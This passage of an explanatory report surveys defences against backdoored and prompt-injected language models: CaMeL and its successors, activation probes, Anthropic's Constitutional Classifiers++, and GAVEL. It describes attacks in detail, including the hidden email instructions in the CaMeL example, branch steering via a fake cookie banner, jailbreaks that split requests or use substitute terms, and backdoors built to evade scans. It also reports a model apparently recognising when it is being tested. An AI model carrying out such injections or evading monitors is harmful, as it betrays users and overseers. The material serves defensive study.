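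A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the mean scores 0. The modules are first trained to summarise text, which brings the score to about 0.3–0.4, and joint training raises it to 0.6–0.8. At 0.7, the rebuilt vector still lacks 30% of the variation, and the score doesn't measure whether the missing part matters.

Anthropic used the method in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In the Russian case, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker because of slight, misleading cues. This led the auditors to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with responses still in the original language.

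That fault resembles a backdoor, although nobody planted it, because bad training data had taught the model to change its behaviour in response to cues that users would not notice. But the odd behaviour had already appeared, so the auditors, unlike a buyer, could examine the conversations in which it happened.

The audit also found cases in which the descriptions showed the model treating a conversation as a test, though its answers gave no sign of this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check this interpretation directly, but they confirmed that such descriptions appeared more often in tests than in real use, and less often when they rewrote the tests to be more realistic. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the descriptions appeared in 26% of problems in one coding benchmark and under 1% of real traffic. Buyers have reason to be cautious about behavioural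 tests, because if a model can distinguish tests from real use, an attacker could make real use the trigger.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes the method as turning Claude's thoughts into text, which is generous because the descriptions sometimes contain false details. For example, a passage about a historical dynasty can produce a description that names a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens.

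Some evidence also suggests that the descriptions reflect what drives the output. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and used the second module to turn the edit into a steering vector. The model's rhyme changed as intended about half the time. Auditors can reasonably use such descriptions as leads, provided they confirm each one by other means, as Anthropic did using its training data.

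The method's main weakness for detecting backdoors is that each description covers an activation from one input. If that input doesn't contain the trigger, the activation may hold nothing about the backdoor to describe. An insurer that wants to try the method can avoid the cost of training the modules, because Anthropic has released trained ones for popular open models.

### Can inspection show that nothing is there?

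Some researchers have argued that only inspecting a model's internals can reliably show that it is not deceiving people, because a deceptive model could fake its answers more easily than its internal computation. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability (the study of how models compute), once held this view but argued against it in 2025. He agrees that testing a model's behavior is deeply flawed, but thinks inspecting its internals is just as flawed.

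Nanda argues that the tools for inspecting a model all introduce errors. Models also pack more concepts into their activations than the activations have dimensions, so the concepts overlap and are hard to separate. An inspector who finds no sign of deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model would be enough to rule it out. Nanda suggests that "highly reliable" might mean a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He doubts that any current approach, internal or external, will reach that standard for systems far more intelligent than people, though he stresses that this is a forecast about future research and that a breakthrough could change it.

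He still wants inspection to be one of several checks, because it is likely to miss different problems than other methods do. Two checks that each miss 20% of problems will together miss only 4% if their failures are unrelated, but still 20% if they miss the same problems. The other checks he suggests include reading the reasoning a model writes down, asking several copies the same question to look for inconsistencies, and setting traps that tempt the model to misbehave. He considers reading the written reasoning a more promising place to start than inspection.

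His point about proving a negative applies fully to backdoors, because failing to find a trigger in a scan doesn't prove that there isn't one. His worry about a system that outwits its inspectors also applies, except that here the attacker who trained the model is the one trying to outwit them. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* introduces backdoors trained so that the model's activations on triggered prompts match those of a clean model, as a careful attacker would try to do.

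The case for inspection is stronger with backdoors than with deception. Researchers can plant backdoors and count how many a scanner finds, but they have no agreed way to confirm that a model is secretly deceptive. Nanda's alternatives to inspection are also less useful against backdoors. Ten copies of a backdoored model will all give harmless answers if none receives the trigger, and a trap works only if it happens to contain the trigger.

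Barez and colleagues support a similar middle position in their survey. They find that standard behavioural measures, such as training on human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, are not robust against sophisticated failures such as deceptive models. But they consider it unclear whether current inspection methods are suitable or sufficient for the failures that behavioural methods handle badly. One risk they list is false confidence from partial understanding, which is the danger for a buyer whose scan found no problems.

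### What each check can establish for a buyer

| Check | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance and signatures | Who published the file, and that nobody has changed it since | That the publisher is honest or had clean training data |
| Behavioural tests | How the model behaves on the inputs tried | How it behaves on a trigger that nobody tried |
| Internal inspection | That a backdoor exists, if the scan produces a working trigger | That the model has no backdoor |

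Signatures are an easy defence against altered copies, so the insurer should get the file from the original developer and check the signature if there is one. A signature doesn't help if the developer trained the model on poisoned data. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that this can happen by accident, and an honest developer would then sign a backdoored model.

Behavioural tests are most useful when the insurer builds them around its own work. It can vary the dates, names and standing instructions in otherwise identical claims and look for decisions that change without a good reason. Even if the insurer finds no backdoor, it will learn how well the model does the job.

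A positive scan is much stronger evidence than a negative one. If the scanner produces a trigger, the insurer can type it in and see what happens, without having to trust the scanner's reasoning. The strength of a clean result depends on the type of backdoor. Suppose one model in 100 has a fixed-reply backdoor like those in Microsoft's tests. With a detection rate of 88% and no false alarms, a clean scan lowers the chance that a model has the backdoor to about 1 in 800. If the scanner can't find that type of backdoor, the chance is still 1 in 100.

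Buyers who access a model through an API can only ask the provider which checks it ran and on which version. If the insurer fine-tunes the model on its own records, it should scan both the downloaded model and the fine-tuned version, since those records may contain text that outsiders wrote.

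## Securing the system while treating the model as opaque

A company that can't rule out a backdoor by scanning its model can instead assume that the model may produce any output, and build the rest of the system so that no output does much damage. This defence covers jailbreaks, prompt injection and backdoors because it doesn't depend on why an output is bad.

### The model as a threat actor

nccdavid (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, an analysis from the security company NCC Group, recommends listing the model itself among the potential attackers. The reason is that anyone who can put text in front of a model may be able to influence what it does next. Suppose a bank's model compares financial records and can read several customers' accounts at once. A customer who manipulates it may see records that the bank's ordinary interface would refuse to show. The remedy is to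 give the model no more access than the person it is serving, and to protect the records with ordinary access controls.

nccdavid has little faith in defences that try to recognise bad text, such as a second model that watches the first. If a system keeps a password in its prompt and censors any answer that contains it, an attacker can ask for the password one letter at a time. A model that never received the password can't reveal it in any form.

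Another security company, CyberArk, has the same rule. Cherp (2025), in *Unlocking New Jailbreaks with AI Explainability*, writes that an LLM "must never be treated as a security control". If a shop's AI assistant may refund up to £100, for example, the payment software has to enforce the limit, because the model may ignore a limit written in its prompt. In SC Media's conference report *RSAC 2025* (2025), Cherp's colleague Shaked Reiner also advises checking all model output before passing it on and giving agents the least access they need. Cherp's team does look inside models. It used their activations to find new jailbreaks, and it proposes supplementing a secure design with detectors that read those activations.

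A model can still take part in important decisions under this rule. nccdavid describes a factory where a model halts production if it detects a threat to life. A faulty or malicious model might not do so, so simple checks for known dangers should be able to stop the machines without the model. False alarms are harder to handle because someone has to decide when to overrule the model.

nccdavid also suggests dividing the work between two models. On a shopping site, one model takes the customer's requests and can act on their account, while the other only summarises product reviews. The first model leaves a placeholder in its answer, and ordinary code replaces it with the summary. A malicious review therefore never reaches the model that can act. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, had proposed much the same arrangement a year earlier.

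### How CaMeL handles a hidden instruction

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, which builds on Willison's pattern and fixes a flaw in it. The flaw is that a model that can't act can still return a false answer, which the rest of the system then uses (Willison, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, 2025).

Suppose a user asks an email assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. A first model, the planner, sees only this request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which in simplified form might be:

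```
message = read_latest_email()
address = extract("Bob's email address", message)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tomorrow", body="See you at the meeting.")
```

A custom interpreter runs the program. On the second line it calls another model, which reads the email but has no tools. This quarantined model has to return its answer in a fixed format, here an email address.

Now suppose an attacker sent the latest email and hid two instructions in it, one to forward the whole inbox to eve@example.com and the other to give that address as Bob's.

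The forwarding instruction fails because the planner wrote the program before anything opened the email, and the program has no forwarding step. The quarantined model reads the instruction but can't send anything. Security researchers call this protecting the control flow, meaning which actions run and in what order.

The false address passes the format check because it is a valid email address, so a system with only the two models would send the reminder to Eve. CaMeL's interpreter, however, records that the address came from the email, an untrusted source. Before sending the reminder, it applies a policy that allows only trusted recipients. If Eve isn't one, the interpreter blocks the reminder or asks the user to approve it. This protects the data flow, meaning the values the actions use.

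The interpreter attaches tags called capabilities to every value. These tags record where the value came from and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A policy is a small Python function that looks at a proposed tool call, its inputs and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". The tags that record who may read a value help prevent leaks. For example, if the user asks the assistant to send a salary file, a policy can deny the call if any recipient isn't allowed to read the file.

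The attacker also can't change the reminder's subject or text, because the planner wrote both. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical treatment of such systems, ran an email example on a CaMeL-style planner, and the correct message went out despite the injection. It also states the principle behind the result, which is that changing data labeled untrusted can't change any value that passes a test for trust.

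The guarantee depends on the policies and on the person who approves exceptions. If the user clicks "yes" without looking, the reminder goes to Eve. Willison quotes the CaMeL paper, which warns about user fatigue and acknowledges that users have to write and maintain the policies.

### Benchmark results and costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks, with hidden instructions in some of the data the agent reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compare several defences using GPT-4o. They could not fully reproduce CaMeL's results, so they report its published figures instead.

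| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Sanitizer | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack, but it completed 29 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent when there was no attack. Under attack, the two completed about the same share. CaMeL also uses more tokens. In the original CaMeL paper, Debenedetti and colleagues report that the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. Some of those tokens can cost less, since Willison notes that the quarantined model can be smaller and cheaper than the planner.

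The Sanitizer, Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own defence, is a model that rewrites each tool's output to remove suspicious instructions. The researchers themselves argue that the benchmark's attacks are too weak, so a score of zero is poor evidence that a filter would stop a determined attacker, even though the Sanitizer looks like the better choice on these figures. CaMeL's zero is more convincing because the system's design explains the result. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks fails as a security measure, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

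*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, later reported a larger loss after adapting CaMeL's released code and running it on all 97 tasks. CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed 29 tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. The adaptation may explain part of the gap from the published result, so a team should measure the loss on its own tasks.

CaMeL fails at some tasks mainly because the planner has to write the program before it sees any data. For example, it has to predict what each tool's output will look like. A harder problem arises when the data determines what to do. An assistant can add the action items in Julia's email to a to-do list, because "add these items" is a fixed step. But it can't carry out whatever Julia asks for, because the planner can't see her request, and letting the email choose the actions would let an attacker choose them too. *Design Patterns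 for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, described in Willison (2025), explicitly makes a similar trade-off, with patterns that gain security by preventing agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

### Successors and products in 2026

Most of the 2026 research extends CaMeL to systems that the original design didn't cover. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts it to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planner can't see the screen, so it must prepare for every likely situation, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That is an upper bound, because the measure counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

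Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, found that several agents can be insecure together even if each one runs CaMeL. In their example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack. One agent reads the database, which contains a hidden instruction, and a coordinating agent puts the resulting summary in its request to a notification agent. The notification agent's planner treats the whole request as coming from its user, so it adds a step that emails the applicants' details to an outsider.

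The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving planner sees only the instructions, but its program can still use the data. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. On a separate set of industrial tasks, CaMeL on each agent lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average.

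CaMeL checks each action only when the program reaches it, so a long task can fail at the last step. Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL to check the whole program before it runs. For example, if a company requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from its network, the check can reject a plan with no approval step and return it to the planner for repair. The check sometimes rejects safe plans because it includes paths the program might never take.

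*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, offers some evidence against the approach. It tested a simplified CaMeL-style check on an agent's commands and found no clear reduction in successful attacks. The only added defence that measurably helped was a model trained to resist injections. *INFUSE* limits the finding to its own adaptation, which left out CaMeL's interpreter and quarantined model. The result suggests that a team adopting only one part of CaMeL's design should not expect the guarantee of the whole.

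Companies have started to put related ideas into products. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced FIDES, a feature of its Agent Framework that labels content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private. The labels follow the content through tool calls. In a scenario Microsoft uses elsewhere, a stranger posts an issue in a public code repository, asking a coding assistant to copy information from a private repository into a public comment. A rule that keeps private data out of public places would block the copy even if the assistant attempted it.

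Google's Chrome browser uses a looser version. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model, the User Alignment Critic, that can veto each action the browsing agent proposes. The critic, partly inspired by CaMeL, receives only a description of the action, never the web page. But the main planner still reads the page, so an injection can influence the plan, and the critic must then detect the bad action. Chrome therefore also limits which sites the agent can use and asks for confirmation before purchases or messages. Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's auto browse feature.

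### Changing the model without changing the defence

CaMeL's guarantee comes from the interpreter and the policies, which are ordinary software. A team can read and test them without knowing how the model represents an instruction or which layer matters. The design needs only text from the model, so the team can also use it with a rented model.

The results from Peters-Gill and colleagues show why this independence is useful. They ran the same 949 attack cases on five models from three suppliers.

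| Model | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL on each agent | With multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

If a company relied on the model's own resistance, its risk would change sharply whenever it changed models. With multi-CaMeL, the measured rate was zero for all five models. A probe is less portable because developers fit it to a particular model's activations and would at least have to retest it after an update.

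Peters-Gill and colleagues advise against concluding from the last row that newer models no longer need outside protection, because the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and in large tests, attackers who adapt have beaten every leading model included. The low rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite may also be misleading. The model completed only 28% of ordinary tasks in the undefended system, so it may have been too weak to carry out the attackers' tasks.

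A model update is more likely to change the system's usefulness than its security. A planner that writes worse programs will complete fewer tasks, so the team still has to test the system after each update. The team also has to review the policies whenever it adds a tool, because the tool may create a new way to send data out, which would need its own rule.

### What outside controls leave exposed

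Controls on actions do little for a chatbot that can only answer questions. If a jailbroken model explains how to make a weapon, the harm is in the answer. Dividing the work between two models leaves a similar gap, and nccdavid accepts that an attacker can still affect the text users see. For example, a malicious review could put a false claim or a scam link into a product summary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) also names output manipulation as a gap in the design and proposes filtering the output. But a filter that looks for certain words can miss an encoded answer. A probe of the model's internals might detect the subject behind the encoding, though its reliability would need to be tested.

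An attacker can also insert wrong content into a permitted action. Suppose the user asks the assistant to tell Bob, a trusted contact, the meeting time given in the latest email, but that email is from an attacker and gives the wrong time. Bob passes the recipient check, so the assistant sends him the wrong time. A stricter policy could ban untrusted data from the message, but then the assistant couldn't do the task.

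Foerster and colleagues demonstrated a version of this that they call branch steering. Their planner routinely includes steps for closing cookie banners, so they hid a fake banner inside an advertisement. The model that reads the screen chose the fake banner, and the agent followed its link to the attacker's site without departing from the approved plan. As defenses, the researchers tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to confirm each click, and designed attacks to get around both.

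Monitoring the model's internals would help with some of these attacks. If an email tells the model to report a false time, the model's activations may show signs of a hidden instruction. If the email just states the wrong time, the model is reading an ordinary sentence correctly, and there is nothing unusual for a probe to detect. Checking the time against the user's calendar would catch the error in both cases.

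Access to model internals can't restore the tasks that CaMeL loses, because the planner would still have to plan without the contents of unread emails. A team could restore them by letting an ordinary agent read and act on emails while a monitor checks its activations, but this would replace CaMeL's security guarantee with some probability of detecting an attack. A monitor could also reduce user fatigue by selecting which actions need approval, but an attacker who evaded it would also bypass approval. Both uses are easier to accept for sorting newsletters than for making payments.

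A tampered model is the hardest case, particularly if its answers look normal. Foerster and colleagues assume that an attacker can't modify the planner. A planner with a backdoor could write a harmful program before any untrusted data arrived. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that CaMeL's policies can still block some unsafe actions when the plan is corrupt. But they can't detect a bad decision that the system allows the model to make. If the insurer's model approves every claim that mentions a certain garage, each approval is a permitted action with a plausible explanation.

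Without examining the model, the insurer can cap the value of automatic approvals, have people review a random sample, and compare approval rates between garages. These measures limit the loss and may eventually expose the pattern. Inspecting the weights before deployment could find the backdoor earlier, but only if the scan can detect backdoors of that type.

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, which *Operationalizing CaMeL* lists as another gap. If a user pastes in a prompt from a website, the planner treats any instruction hidden in it as the user's own. A probe on the planner might detect the instruction, but the interface could also have users mark pasted text as data, which would keep it away from the planner.

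Someone who reads another customer's text from a KV cache never calls a tool, so the policies that check tool calls never run. An operator that otherwise treats the model as opaque still has to protect the cache.

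## Monitoring activations while the model runs

To stop a chatbot from giving a dangerous answer, the operator has to recognise the answer as the model writes it. Operators usually add a guard model, a second model that reads the text going in and out. An operator that runs the model on its own machines can also put a probe on the activations, even if every attacker it expects can only send text.

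### Why read activations if attackers can only send text

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) describe an attacker who can put any text in front of a model but knows nothing about its weights or activations. They consider this the most realistic attacker for deployed autonomous systems. A guard model receives the same text the attacker sees, so it gives the defender no information advantage. A defender who reads the activations has data that this attacker can't see.

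A model computes its activations from the text of a request, so a good enough reader could work out anything they contain about the request from that text. But a smaller guard model may fail to understand a request in an unusual code, while the main model has to make some sense of the code to answer it. If the main model's activations then resemble those from a plainly worded request on the same subject, a probe may recognise them. Using activations also saves the defender money, because the model has to compute them anyway.

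Translation offers a simple test of this idea. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trained a detector on activations from English examples and tested it on four kinds of misuse in Spanish and Mandarin. The detector caught 86–98% of the harmful conversations and flagged at most 2% of the harmless ones, which is about as well as it did in English. Almost every word had changed, so it must have picked up something closer to the meaning. However, the translations weren't designed to evade detection, as an attacker's messages might be.

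Khatri and colleagues offer less evidence on disguised wording than their argument needs. They trained small neural networks, or probes, on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B and report an F1 score of 99.1% on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts. (F1 combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct.) But they used only the collection's plainly worded prompts and left out its jailbreaks. On two other collections the probes scored 82.7% and 83.5%, close to the 84.4% and 81.9% scored by WildGuard, a guard model with 7 billion parameters. The probes were also trained on examples from the same collections, which makes the test easier, and the paper leaves resistance to attacks for future work.

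Their argument about delay is easier to accept. If an operator puts one filter before the model and another after it, the user waits for

prompt filter + model + response filter + 2 × network delay

If each filter takes 100 milliseconds, the model takes 500 and the network delay is 20, the total is 740 milliseconds. A probe runs alongside the model, so the user waits only for the slower of the two. In the experiments, the probes took under 1 millisecond and the model typically took 50–500. Adding up the times gives a worst case for guard models, however, because some of them check an answer in pieces while the model is still writing it.

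If the company serves an open-weight model, an attacker can use a downloaded copy to look for wording that makes the activations appear harmless. They would still lack the probe's parameters, unless the company published them.

### How Anthropic came to use a probe

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, gives the most detailed account of a probe in a commercial service. It describes four versions of a system that stops Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first three examine only text, and the fourth uses a probe because of their drawbacks.

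The last-generation system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers got past the first by splitting a harmful request into pieces and scattering them through harmless material. They got past the second by having the model answer in substitute terms, which were sometimes meaningless without the prompt. These disguises also make the model perform worse. Two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. The gap between the two worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces performance less.

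Anthropic's next version used a single "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. The third version therefore added a first stage, in which a small model screened all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a larger one. That version used less than a fifth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, although much of the saving came from a newer, more efficient large classifier.

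The first stage accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute because it had to read every exchange. A probe could do the same job with almost no compute.

### The cost of a probe

The paper works through an example with Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, which it describes as having 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. A linear probe on every layer does one multiplication and one addition per activation, so for each token it needs

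2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations

or about 377,000. The alternative is a small external classifier with 4 billion parameters. Running a language model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 8 billion here, so the probe needs about 21,000 times less computation.

By the same rule, the 27-billion-parameter model itself needs about 54 billion operations per token. The external classifier would add 15% to that, and the probe less than a thousandth of 1%. These figures cover only the arithmetic. The operator also has to get the activations out of the serving software and collect labelled examples.

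### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

Anthropic's probe has to give a score after every token, because the aim is to stop a harmful answer before the user has all of it. It uses the formula from the toy example, with the activations from all layers joined into one long vector. Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to its training.

The first change is smoothing. A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless answer, so the training uses the average over the last 16 tokens:

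z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−15)] / 16

Here z(t) is the probe's score at token t. Suppose 15 tokens score −2 and one scores 8. The average is (8 − 30)/16, or about −1.4, which is below zero, so the probe classifies the passage as harmless. If all 16 tokens score 1, the average is 1, and the probe classifies the passage as harmful. The live system uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

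The second change deals with a flaw in the labels. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. For example, two answers might open with the same paragraph on the history of chemistry, and only one then turn to making a weapon. Ordinary training would penalize the probe for calling that paragraph harmless in the harmful answer and for calling it harmful in the harmless one, so the probe would learn to assign an innocent paragraph about a 50% probability of being harmful.

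Anthropic's training instead gives each position a share of the total penalty that depends on its score:

share(t) = exp(z̄(t)/τ) / sum of exp(z̄(k)/τ) over all positions k

The constant τ sets how strongly the penalty concentrates on high scores, and the researchers used τ = 1. If an exchange has three positions with scores of −3, −1 and 2, their shares are about 0.6%, 5% and 95%. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore score the opening low with almost no penalty if it scores a later position high. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the penalty falls on the most suspicious position. This suits a live monitor, where one false alarm is enough to cut off a good answer.

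Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. They set the threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the small text classifier from the earlier first stage, and nearly as well as the larger one from the second. Leaving out either training change made the results worse.

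Using fewer layers had the same effect. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise guard models that use only the last layer, and they build a detector, SIREN, from selected neurons across many layers. Khatri and colleagues' probes, which read only the last layer, may therefore have missed useful signals.

The probe's one clear weakness was that it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Used alone, it would have annoyed chemists and biologists in particular.

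### The two-stage system in use

In the final version, the probe watches every exchange as Claude writes. If its score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a text classifier that Anthropic built from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Suppose the probe gives a biology lesson a score of 2.0, the classifier gives it −3.0, and the system refuses anything above 0. The final score is 0.55 × 2.0 + 0.45 × (−3.0) = −0.25, so the system allows the lesson. If the classifier had given −1.0, the final score would have been 0.65 and the system would have refused. The probe's score still carries slightly more than half the weight after the probe escalates a case.

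Anthropic tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which a new system normally records its decisions without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%. At those rates, out of every 100,000 exchanges, the text classifier would read about 5,500 and the system would refuse 50. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attempts to get dangerous information, so the 0.05% isn't an error rate.

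| Version | Computing cost, relative to the last generation | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in stages | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The reduction in added computing is the most convincing improvement. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its original classifiers added 23% to the computing needed to run the model. If the last-generation system in the table added a similar amount, the new one would add less than 1%.

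The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's 0.05% with the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original system, but their own last-generation version refused only 0.073% of traffic. The two versions in between had no probe and refused less than the new one. The probe greatly reduced the compute needed to run the system, but it did not reduce refusals.

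Anthropic tested the defense by offering rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could get past it. Each had to find one method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unprotected model. Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on roughly 198,000 attempts and found one such method, which took 30 hours to develop. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions.

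One success is too few for a precise comparison. If the new system were as vulnerable as the version with two text classifiers, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.7 high-risk methods on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. At the last generation's rate, the average would be 3.7, and attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions between campaigns, and the systems protected different Claude models. It is fair to conclude that the new system held up about as well as the ones that use more compute, and perhaps better.

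The result also depends on who attacks. Against the version with two text classifiers, experts outside the reward programme found methods that worked on every question, after considerable effort and with automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that bugs in the surrounding software can let attacks through even if the classifiers are perfect. A team should therefore test the whole path, including what happens if the probe crashes or its score arrives late.

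### Whether the probe adds anything to a text classifier

For an operator that already has a good text classifier, the probe can save money, and Cunningham and colleagues have some evidence that it also catches different attacks than the classifier does.

Each classifier scored the same jailbreak attempts, and the researchers compared how the classifiers ranked them from most to least suspicious. They used the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was lower between the probe and the larger text classifier than between the two text classifiers. When one classifier ranks an attempt low and the other ranks it high, the first has usually missed an attack that the second could catch, because nearly every exchange in the set was an attack.

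As expected, the probe and the larger text classifier together let fewer attacks through than either did alone, while adding the smaller text classifier to the larger one helped only a little. The researchers chose the best mixture for each pair using the same attacks they measured the results on, which overstates how well all the combinations work. For the probe, though, an equal mixture was already close to the best, so the choice can't have mattered much.

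It is less clear why the probe makes different mistakes from the text classifiers. Activations may contain clues that are hard to find in the text. But the probe also used activations from Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model that may be better at recognizing disguised requests than the small models behind the text classifiers. A text classifier as large as Claude Sonnet 4 might catch many of the same attacks. For most operators this makes little practical difference, because running such a classifier on all traffic would be very expensive, while the probe uses the larger model's activations at almost no extra cost.

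### Rules over activations: GAVEL

Anthropic's probe gives one score for a narrow group of subjects. An operator with many policies would need many probes, and a score doesn't explain why a conversation set off an alarm. GAVEL, the system from the translation test, breaks behaviour into smaller parts and lets operators combine them in rules. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* reported on GAVEL's presentation at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference and compared GAVEL with Snort and YARA, two established tools for which security teams write and share detection rules.

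Rozenfeld and colleagues call the parts cognitive elements. They defined 23, such as threatening someone, discussing taxation or asking for payment details. One of their rules for tax scams is

threatening someone AND taxation

A conversation about tax returns doesn't trigger the rule, and neither does a threat in a crime story. An operator sets the system up in four steps:

1. It collects short example texts for each element. Rozenfeld and colleagues used 300 per element, all written by GPT-4.1.
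2. It has its own model revise each text while thinking about the element, and records the activations. The researchers found that this gave clearer signals than simply having the model read the text.
3. It trains a small neural network to recognise the elements from those activations. The network can detect several at once.
4. While the model runs, the software keeps a list of the elements that have appeared in the conversation and checks it against the rules. If a rule applies, the software can stop the answer, replace it or steer the model. The tests covered only detection.

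The examples and rules are ordinary text, so one company can share them with another that uses a different model. Each operator still has to train its own detector, as the researchers did for four open-weight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

In the main test, on Mistral 7B, GAVEL averaged 96% balanced accuracy over nine kinds of misuse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful conversations caught and the share of harmless ones passed. A more conventional classifier, trained on activations from whole categories of misuse, averaged 92% and wrongly flagged 7% of harmless conversations. GAVEL wrongly flagged at most 2% in any category, even though the harmless conversations were on closely related subjects.

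GAVEL did worse on conversations from other sources. It wrongly flagged 8.8% of conversations in UltraChat, a public set of general conversations, and 0.8% in another public set. GPT-4.1 wrote both the training examples and the main test conversations, so the low error rates in the main test may partly reflect a familiar style. With an 8.8% false-positive rate, GAVEL could serve as a first stage that sends doubtful cases to another check, but an operator could hardly refuse everything it flags.

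The rules themselves can also be too broad. The election propaganda rule applies if the model is creating content and the subject is electoral politics, which would include a neutral leaflet on how to register to vote. With GAVEL, however, an operator can easily see which elements and words triggered a rule and can narrow it without retraining the detector.

Rozenfeld and colleagues also tested disguised wording more directly by comparing GAVEL with GPT-4, which they had told exactly what to look for. The two did equally well on plain conversations. When they padded the harmful conversations with harmless chatter, GPT-4's detection rate fell to 12% for conversations that encouraged delusions and 15% for election interference, while GAVEL still caught more than 85% in every category. In another test, a model slipped self-promotion into medical advice. GAVEL caught 73% of these cases, and GPT-4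 caught 24%.

However, GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a newer model would probably be harder to distract. The attacks were also aimed at a monitor that reads text. An attacker who knew the rules would try to do harm without triggering the elements, for example by running a tax scam that never sounds like a threat. Rozenfeld and colleagues think this would be difficult because avoiding the elements removes part of what makes the scam work, but they did not test it.

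### Reading another model's activations: Zenity

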